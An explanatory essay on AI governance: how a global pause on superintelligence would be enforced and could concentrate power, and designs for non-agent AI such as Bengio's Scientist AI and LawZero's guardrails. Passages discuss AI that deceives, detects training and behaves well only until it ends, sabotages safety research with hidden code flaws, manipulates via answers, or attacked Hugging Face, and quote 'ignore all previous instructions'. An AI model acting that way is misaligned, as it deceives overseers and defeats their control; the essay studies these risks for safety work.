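A lasting pause needs somebody to enforce it, and anyone able to stop every dangerous AI project in the world would be very powerful. Carlsmith worries about this concentration of power more than any other way restraint could do more harm than good.

### From a ban to a single authority

Within one country, a regulator could approve AI systems without controlling them, as regulators already do with aircraft. Companies would still compete, and courts and police would enforce the regulator's decisions.

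Stopping every project would require someone who can find large computing clusters and secret research anywhere in the world, and compel governments that refuse to cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accept in an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that it would need this kind of strict enforcement. But no neutral body could do this, and neither the US nor China would want to show its AI secrets to inspectors who might work for the other.

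Carlsmith therefore sees pressure for states to merge their AI work into a single project, as in proposals for a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, or for one state to become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, the people who decide which AI to allow would also control the most powerful AI.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues only partly avoids this. It would bar both governments and companies from building superintelligence, so nobody would control one while the treaty held. But a council of two countries would run the treaty at first, and one suggested condition for lifting the ban is a single development project under worldwide monitoring. If the ban were lifted on that condition, that one project could control superintelligence.

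The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) tries to keep many companies in business. Under its "Plan A", the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and each can disable the other's AI chips. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that the plan explains in detail how the two countries would watch and threaten each other, but barely explains how they would decide what to permit. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on a ban. The reviewer also worries that a government could use its power over the other's chips for unrelated purposes. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, China might gain by disabling everyone's chips. One of the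 plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

### Which kinds of restraint concentrate power

A company that drops out of the race gives up power without giving anyone else new authority. Burning a lead, which means slowing down while ahead, carries almost as little risk of concentrating power, although racing to get the lead may already have concentrated it. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about ordinary domestic regulation, which gives the state somewhat more power, but governments already decide whether companies may sell new drugs or fly new aircraft.

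He expects a treaty to be more dangerous, because its inspectors would have to overcome enormous commercial and military incentives to cheat. That could require more intrusive monitoring than any existing arms control agreement does. How intrusive it would be depends on whether inspectors can just count chips or have to watch researchers too.

Restraint imposed by military superiority concentrates the most power. In 2024, Amodei described an "entente" of democracies that would use AI to gain a military advantage, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly proposed that the US offer China a deal once the US was clearly going to win the AI race. Such a coalition could enforce safety rules, but it would first have to win the kind of race that the rules are meant to prevent. Carlsmith is wary of this approach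 even when the dominant coalition is democratic.

States might also restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. This needs no central authority, but he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because a country might develop good defences against sabotage.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

The researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) argued against an indefinite pause in an online debate in 2023. He was unsure about a brief pause but doubted it would stay brief. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause might last for decades if it could end only when someone proved AI safe, because an AI might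 hide its intentions even under close examination. Governments might also keep extending the pause because they feared that capabilities would jump suddenly when it ended.

Matthew Barnett argued that the temptation to break a long pause would keep growing. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, and a country that built advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He thought 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI treaty's ban begins, might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computation cost about $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban on chipmaking raised prices elevenfold, they could return to their earlier level in about a decade. Researchers can also improve algorithms by running small experiments and sharing ideas, so governments would have to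 police what people normally consider free speech.

He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He also feared that the damage would outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it was.

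Zach Stein-Perlman replied in the debate that people and governments would almost certainly rather end the pause than live under totalitarian rule. If he is right, a pause that needs a police state will probably collapse before it produces one. Matthew Barnett answered that this would still be a reason not to campaign for an indefinite pause. He also thought Stein-Perlman was too confident, since about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies.

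Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. They think a ban adopted today need not affect ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do. But they accept that if research continues, a laptop might be enough for serious AI development in ten years. In *Why a research ban?*, they write that controls would then have to be onerous and would fail sooner. They and Matthew Barnett largely agree about what would make a ban oppressive, but disagree about whether governments can avoid an oppressive ban by stopping research while dangerous AI still needs thousands of chips.

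If research can't be stopped, the rules may have to tighten quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, their limit on undeclared clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to keep the same level of control. If the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the limit would reach one chip in almost seven years.

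### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher in the 2023 debate, argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Researchers make AI safer by testing it and correcting the faults they find. A pause would have left them with nothing stronger to test than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align quite well. She cited the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI to study and produced theories that she considered mostly useless or misleading.

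She also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries and allow hardware to keep improving. Less careful researchers would then move abroad or work in secret. When the pause ended, the hardware overhang might give one or a few AIs immense power.

Her point about research is weaker now than in 2023, because a pause that let people keep using existing models would leave researchers with far more capable systems to study. But they still couldn't test their methods on the next generation. Her other two points depend on the design of the pause, and the MIRI treaty is meant to address them by covering every country and restricting chip research.

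Belrose thought a truly global pause was unlikely, but she estimated a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny if governments managed one. She put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%. David Manheim objected that her estimate of tyranny didn't distinguish between a world body with military powers and a standard treaty with inspections. She replied that she had allowed for an ordinary treaty but thought enforcement would very likely require global governance.

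Her comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let *d* be the amount by which a pause lowers the chance of losing control of AI, *q* the amount by which it raises the chance of lasting tyranny, and *v* how bad that tyranny would be compared with loss of control. Counting only these two dangers, a pause is worthwhile when

*d* > *q* × *v*.

Even with the figures from Belrose most favourable to a pause, a *d* of 2% and a *q* of 30%, a pause would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than a fifteenth as bad as loss of control. But if a pause cut the risk of losing control from 30% to 10% and raised the chance of tyranny by 5 percentage points, it would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad. Belrose's 30% to 40% is also the total chance of tyranny under a pause, while *q* should include only the increase over the chance without one.

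### What inspectors could see

Critics of Plan A objected that its chip controls would create a surveillance state. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares the controls to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He expects the chip industry to move from about average regulation to the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries, with little effect on most people. The rules would initially exempt phones and laptops, because training one frontier model on them would take an estimated 5% to 10% of all those in the world, linked together. He acknowledges some real losses of freedom. Companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and governments might tax or redesign consumer chips if production grew much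 faster than expected.

The comparison works well for factories and data centres but less well for a treaty that also tracks researchers, and it doesn't settle what governments could learn from the data centres they inspect. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly all AI use, at a time when people would rely on AI to run businesses and political campaigns. The plan forbids companies to store some consumers' conversations, but this full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing, while up to 100 billion would have no such protection. At those limits, about a millionth of the world's AI computing would be fully private. The author who replied said the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models.

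### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Restraint could also shift power between countries. Democracies might regulate their companies while authoritarian states didn't, or a joint pause might give a lagging country time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this downside, which at worst could be permanent domination by an authoritarian state.

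A common limit on training favours countries that haven't reached it yet, whereas an ideal pause would freeze every country in its current position. Scher and colleagues concede that America would give up its technological lead under their treaty. Plan A would require companies to publish their research. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the US would then lose a large part of its lead over China, and the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets.

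It isn't clear how much that lead is worth. *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the lead at perhaps eight months in AI model quality, but notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. An eight-month lead might decide who dominates the world if AI advanced fast enough and its owner could control it. But a democracy would gain nothing from building the first superintelligence if it then lost control of it. The more likely superintelligence is to stay under control, the more a country risks by letting a rival build it first.

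### How a race concentrates power

Scher and colleagues expect that, without restraint, a private company would build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. Alexander describes a more gradual version, in which one company's AI takes over most paid work and the government then shares or seizes the company's power. AI could also replace the officials, judges and journalists who now stand in the way of a would-be dictator.

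Plan A is meant to prevent this by gradually raising a common limit on AI capabilities and giving middle powers a share of the chips. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. If the plan worked, restraint would reduce the danger of both tyranny and losing control, and *q* would be negative.

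Carlsmith agrees that a slowdown could give societies time to protect their checks and balances. But he warns that power can become more concentrated during a pause, whereas technical knowledge about safety is unlikely to decline. Even if a ban is better than leaving superintelligence to ten people, thirty years of enforcing it could still leave power in fewer hands than before.

### Safeguards and how well they last

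Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making powers expire unless renewed, and requiring transparency. Scher and colleagues add narrow legal mandates and control by several countries. But governments may adopt the controls without the safeguards. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that every plan to spread power closely resembles one that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that those people will prefer the second plan. Alexander concedes that a government might ban open-weight models without requiring research to be published.

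Divided oversight is harder to drop when a rival depends on it. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that states and an international computing authority all be able to monitor and halt AI, so that none of them could rule unchecked. This arrangement could last a long time between the US and China, because each would want to keep watching the other. But neither would have much reason to protect the other's citizens from their own government. That protection would depend on each country's courts, legislatures and voters, and the same proposal warns that automation could erode democratic accountability. So a treaty could keep working between states long after it stopped protecting the people inside them.

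Expiry dates, often called sunset clauses, probably weaken fastest. Legislators could let a pause lapse after two years and return to roughly the world they had left. After twenty years, there might be a large overhang, and ending the pause could restart the race overnight, so legislators would face heavy pressure to renew it. Separate expiry dates for particular powers, such as the power to question researchers, might hold up better because legislators could drop one power without ending the whole pause.

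Enforcing restraint also makes it harder to be open about research. Publishing methods would help outsiders check that a company hadn't trained the army's AI to be secretly loyal to the company. But hidden projects could use the same methods, and this would become more dangerous as they needed fewer chips. Governments could avoid this problem by publishing how inspectors use their powers, even if they kept the research secret.

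Privacy-preserving checks could improve with time. If a chip could prove that it wasn't training a large model, inspectors wouldn't need to read what its users typed, and they could visit less often. But this wouldn't be enough once inspectors also had to control how people used existing models.

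## Designs for AI that is not an agent

Countries might be more willing to give up superintelligent agents if they could get much of what they want from a safer kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design for such an AI and hope that it would make global rules easier to agree on.

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and working towards them. Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three to threaten human control, so removing any one would remove most of the danger. Proposals for tool AI differ mainly in which part they remove and how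 they prevent it from returning.

### A program that only shows its answer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for tool AI in 2012, as part of a critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). His main example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. It plans routes far better than its users do, but it has no reason to trick them, and they can ignore any route they dislike.

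Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and other options that scored well. Programmers can usually choose which of the two to write. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could leave out the step of acting even in a very general AI.

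He also answered two objections. A tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action, but it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. It might also need to improve itself to become powerful, but programmers could stop that process after a set number of rounds and keep the resulting tool.

Karnofsky had already sketched such a program in an exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011). The program goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that this leaves all the difficult parts unexplained: how the program would determine what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, search for plans, and explain what it found.

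No real search can check every possible action. Even for a Rubik's Cube, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves any position in 20. When Yudkowsky was writing, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. A general planning program would therefore return a good plan that its search happened to find, and that plan could have features nobody asked for.

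Explaining the tool's plans to people creates a further problem. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't tell from the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the answer. Programmers might make the tool favor plans that people can understand, but then it has to predict how people will react to each explanation and choose between explanations on that basis. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The program would count this as a success because the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate.

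Karnofsky's proposal partly meets this objection, because his tool only has to summarise its calculation and gets no reward for misleading anyone. This works for mapping software, where programmers can write the display themselves, but a superintelligent tool would have to choose among many possible explanations of a plan that nobody fully understands. If its training rewards explanations for their effects on people, it teaches the tool to influence people, even though the tool only produces text. A safe design therefore must choose answers without scoring their predicted effects.

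### Oracles and services

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle, which also only answers questions. Bostrom, who studied oracles with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg and later discussed them in *Superintelligence*, thought an oracle might have goals of its own. In that case, its operators would have to confine it, for example by cutting it off from the internet and limiting it to short answers. Karnofsky thought this described an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool would have no motive to get out.

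Confinement also can't remove an oracle's most important way of affecting the world, since its answers are useful only if people act on them. Bengio and colleagues consider an oracle that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. One good strategy would be to use its answers to make the world more predictable.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested that advanced AI would develop as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources, and some would help engineers develop new services. Together, the services could do what people want from a superintelligent agent, although none would need long-term goals. People could also use one service to check another's work.

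The general-purpose models that followed match only part of this picture. A single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so AI is much more general than a set of specialised services. But the models became general before they became very agentic, which supports Karnofsky and Drexler against anyone who expected generality and agency to arrive together. Bengio and colleagues say a model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards by rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Even without that step, a user can write a goal into the prompt and connect the model's output to software that acts on it. The leading companies now build general agents on purpose, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing much more than a bounded task.

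### Aguirre's rule of three features

Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* would rule out AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability. It starts from what people should be allowed to build and leaves most of the engineering open. Systems with only one of the three features are the least problematic. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would take major effort to manage.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Under the rule |
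|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Yes | No | No | Least problematic |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Least problematic |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | No | No | Yes | Least problematic |
| Leading model that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Needs careful management |
| The same model running as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

The first three examples are Aguirre's. The last two apply his rule to today's best models, and the same model appears in both rows because its autonomy depends partly on the software around it. A regulator would therefore have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them. Control over use is also the largest gap in the MIRI treaty. The three features are also matters of degree, so somebody would have to decide how much autonomy counts. Aguirre would also limit computing power to prevent superintelligence.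 He would restrict which models companies can publish, because users can usually remove the safety measures from a published model.

Aguirre requires tools to be under meaningful human control, which means that people should make the important decisions and any autonomous part of the system should come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. By a guarantee, he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other industries where failures kill people. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025, engineers could prove only simple properties of quite short programs, though Aguirre expected AI to make much longer proofs possible.

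A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The program halts when someone presses this button" is easy enough to formalise, but "the program does no harm" is not. Bengio and colleagues say that formally defining the difference between right and wrong behaviour seems impossible without listing every case. Researchers may therefore be able to prove that an off switch works long before they can prove that an AI behaves well.

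Aguirre's way of getting more from tools resembles Drexler's. Engineers would combine AI models with ordinary software, keeping each part well short of general human-level AI and letting people monitor how the parts work together. The whole system could then be general and highly capable, provided it remained strictly controllable. This assumes that safe parts stay safe when connected, which the rule doesn't establish.

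Aguirre thinks AI tools can be dangerous in the way a chainsaw is, rather than a pet tiger. He thinks societies can probably manage them, at least while they stay about as powerful as the best systems when he was writing in 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so even a world that followed his rule might now have tools more powerful than the ones he was fairly confident societies could manage.

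### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the most detailed attempt to build a general and highly capable AI that isn't an agent. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues call this design Scientist AI. It is meant to avoid two training methods that they blame for the danger of current systems. The first, reinforcement learning, rewards a system for the results of its actions, which encourages it to pursue those results by any means that work. The second, imitating human text, may teach a system human drives, including self-preservation.

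Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, in the form of statements about what causes what. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system's only task is to estimate that probability, so it doesn't pick an answer for its effect on the user.

The world model would never settle on a single theory. It would give each one a weight, following Bayes' rule:

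weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

The first factor gives more weight to simple theories. If two theories fit the data equally well and one takes 10 more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1,024 times less weight. To answer a question, the inference machine takes a weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a new drug a 40% chance of causing serious harm and the other gives it no chance. Ordinary training might produce a network that relies entirely on the second theory and predicts no harm, since the data don't favor either theory. Averaging the two theories gives a 20% chance of harm, which would be enough to stop most trials. Bengio and colleagues consider this caution one of the design's main safety advantages, because overconfident mistakes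 are especially dangerous when the stakes are high.

In practice, nobody can list all the theories, so neural networks would have to approximate the calculation. The world model would learn from real data. The inference machine could then train mostly on artificial examples that the world model generates, much as AlphaGo became superhuman by playing against itself. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network and a lot of practice. Bengio and colleagues expect science to work similarly, with theories that are short to state but take a lot of computation to apply. If they are right, the supply of human text would no longer limit training, and more computing power would keep bringing the answers closer to the correct probabilities.

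Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current systems, which some experiments suggest become more deceptive as developers train them with more compute. But their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite compute, so a real system could miss a good theory entirely. They compare the search to exploring mountains with only an altimeter, where the only way to be sure of finding every peak is to visit every point on the map. They suggest giving the network all existing human theories as a starting point, and putting error margins around its probabilities so that people can be more cautious when its estimates are uncertain. Neither measure helps much against a danger that no human theory describes and the network has not found.

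The training methods are also unproven at the necessary scale. Bengio and colleagues want to use generative flow networks, which learn to produce each theory with a probability proportional to its weight instead of searching for the best one. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, using much smaller networks than frontier AI uses.

### Why it is meant to have no goals

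A system could make accurate predictions and still have goals. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the design, gives the example of a footballer who has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. If he plays for Brazil, he can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly.

Scientist AI's training is meant not to reward similar behavior. It compares the system's probabilities with a fixed dataset and adjusts the network to fit the data better. The system's answers can't change that data, so influencing the world never improves its score. LawZero calls this property consequence-invariance. Developers would also have to avoid subtler kinds of feedback, such as choosing between versions of the system by how well their predictions turned out after release. They could record those results as data for a later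 system, but not use them to reward the current one.

The system also has very little choice about what to say. If every question has one correct probability, the system can't choose between equally good answers to get the outcome it prefers. But if *X* is impossible, any answer fits a question about the probability of *Y* given *X*, because that probability is the chance of both divided by the chance of *X*, which is zero divided by zero. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely unlikely premises.

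When predictions are self-fulfilling, an AI can also choose among several accurate ones. A forecast that a bank will fail might make it fail, while a forecast that it will survive might save it, so either could be accurate. In 2012, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay noticed a similar problem, that it wasn't clear whether a tool should predict what happens if people carry out a plan or if the tool merely displays it. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about an imagined world in which the AI's answer affects nothing, for example because someone deletes it immediately. A second copy of the AI could then judge whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

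Bengio and colleagues take further precautions against a hidden agent forming inside the system. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't follow a plan from one answer to the next. A theory that contained a secret agenda would need extra bits to describe, and even 10 bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. The agenda would also waste computing power, making the system's ordinary predictions worse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research. The penalty for length applies to the theories, but the neural network that approximates them could contain something its designers never wrote down.

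None of this stops a person from turning the system into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers, and feed the results into the next question. Bengio and colleagues accept that preventing this takes security, laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards.

### Three uses

Bengio and colleagues propose using the system first for scientific research. It would identify the experiments that should help most in determining which theory is right, people would carry them out, and the results would become new data. The system would do much of a scientist's work without controlling a laboratory. For work in a single field, developers could also train smaller systems on only the relevant science.

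Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail, checking each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. It would consider several plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026), which gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch, treats Scientist AI's forecasts as one part of a larger system that would still need independent checks and controls on what the agent can do.

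Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to help work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. An untrusted agent could sabotage this research, for example by suggesting code with a hidden flaw. They think the world may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against rogue ones, since treaties can't remove that risk entirely. Scientist AI could support a long ban on superintelligent agents, but its designers also see it as a possible way to build one safely.

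### The safety argument of 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concentrating on the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities. They tried to put an upper limit on the probability that training goes wrong.

Its training data would separate facts from what people say. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count directly as facts. If a newspaper reports that a minister resigned, the data would record that the newspaper said so, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. For instance, a passage in which somebody pleads not to be switched off becomes evidence about that person instead of an example to copy. LawZero expects tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions" to work much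 less well, because the system would only register that someone wrote those words. But the 2026 paper's safety argument does not cover deliberately misleading queries. The paper also describes what sorting the data must achieve, but does not give a finished method for doing it.

The Predictor would act as its own guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the user saw the answer, and the probability otherwise. LawZero supposes the first figure is 30%. If the second were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the system would return "no prediction".

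A Predictor could defeat this check by underestimating the harm its answers would do. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if it would cause more than a set level of harm even with the guardrail in place. Their main theorem can be written as

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any group were dangerous, and training made them up to 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

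The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a major disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. If a takeover needed 20 wrong safety judgements, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. But one false belief could cause many wrong judgements at once, so the mistakes might not be independent. They also argue that *C* is small because training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause, and so favours dangerous ones only by accident. That seems plausible for a system trained exactly as they describe, but researchers would need experiments to find out how large such accidents can be.

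The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfectly honest Predictor's guardrail would let the hazard through. The argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which asking it questions would not reveal. They think a hidden agent would still have to make the kind of coordinated errors that their theorem covers.

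### What LawZero has built so far

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it called essential for training and testing the main components of Scientist AI at scale. Scientist AI had therefore been developed in theory well before it could be tested at the size of today's leading models.

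LawZero's researchers have also run experiments on existing models. In one that LawZero describes, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while the model processed a particular sentence. They tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. All the models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers have switched off signals during training and sometimes add noise when running a model, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training. An agent with that ability might behave well only until training ends. This is a reason to want an AI without motives to do so, but the experiment doesn't test whether Scientist AI would lack them.

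LawZero's first product will probably be less ambitious than the full design. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, and that an entirely new model might come later. The 2025 paper described a similar short-term plan to adapt a language model to explain and estimate risks. Such a guardrail would start from a model trained to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. To supervise the strongest agents, LawZero would therefore have to keep improving its predictor as companies built stronger ones.

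## Why tools tend to become agents

Even if engineers can build a powerful AI that isn't an agent, people may turn it into one because agents are more useful, or it may come to behave like one without anybody intending it. If these pressures are strong, a rule that permits only tools will need constant enforcement.

### Why competition favours agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools. Agents would be more useful, on this argument, because people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks for a route wants to reach the destination, and might prefer not to drive at all. When a tool leaves a person to act on its answer, the work has to wait for that person, and the delay matters more as AI gets faster.

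Suppose an AI takes 5 seconds to work out each step of a task and a person takes 20 seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes the work five times as fast. If a better AI needs only half a second per step, the time per step with the person falls only from 25 seconds to 20.5. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. But the better AI working alone is 41 times as fast as the pair. A company that gave up a fivefold speedup for the sake of safety might not give up a 41-fold one.

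The person may also stop contributing. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The argument from intelligence is that an agent can learn more than a tool because it can look for the data it would learn most from, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it. For example, finding the load at which a beam breaks, to within a thousandth of the possible range, would take on the order of 1,000 beams if the loads were chosen at random. It takes about ten if each load is chosen in light of the previous result, because each test halves the remaining range. Branwen finds similar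 gains throughout machine learning, in systems that choose which examples to train on or how long to work on a problem. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also do anything a tool can by answering and doing nothing else, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool, and it should do better wherever acting helps.

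However, most of these choices don't require goals in the outside world. A network that decides which part of a picture to examine has no reason to seek power, and AlphaGo planned only moves on the board. Scientist AI is meant to choose informative experiments for people to run. A tool could therefore keep much of an agent's advantage in intelligence, though it would learn more slowly wherever people had to run the experiments.

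The argument that agents are more useful than tools is harder to answer. Drexler expected specialised services to win in the market, but a better reply is that companies lose business by being cautious only when some competitors can avoid the same precautions. Every airline has to pay for pilots, so none loses business by employing them. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure to build them to remain.

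### How a short program makes an agent

Turning a tool into an agent takes very little engineering if the tool can answer the question "what should be done next?" A programmer can write a loop that works like this:

1. A person writes down a goal, such as getting a company's overdue invoices paid.
2. The program sends the AI model the goal and a record of everything done so far, and asks for the next step.
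3. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the accounts or an email to a customer.
4. The program carries out the command.
5. The program adds the result to the record and returns to step 2, unless the model has replied that the goal is met or the program has reached a preset limit.

In the first round, the model might output a request for a list of unpaid invoices. In the second, with the list in the record, it might output a letter to the customer who owes most. A week later, with the customer's excuse added to the record, it might output an offer to accept payment in instalments. A tool could give any one of these answers. The model may keep no memory between questions, as Bengio and colleagues intend for Scientist AI, but the record serves as an external memory.

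A similar loop works even with a system that only estimates probabilities. The program lists some possible actions, asks how likely the goal is if somebody takes each one, and carries out the action with the highest value of

P(goal | action, record so far).

Asking about each of 20 possible actions at each of ten steps takes 200 questions. Checking every possible ten-step plan would take about 10¹³ questions, so the method is clumsy unless something else, such as an ordinary language model, suggests which actions are worth considering.

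Running a weak model in a loop can't make it a capable agent. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish only 37% of tasks that take 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90%. But developers also want their tools to make fewer mistakes, so improving a model as a tool also makes it a better agent.

A better reply is that an agent of this kind is easier to supervise than one whose goals formed during training. Its goal is written in plain words, anyone can read the record, and stopping the program stops the agent. These advantages hold if the model has no hidden goals of its own and somebody reads the record, which is less likely when the agent takes thousands of steps.

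### Agents in use by 2026

The market has moved much as Branwen expected. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, which it describes as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Muse and its OpenAI rival, Dots, can access users' emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

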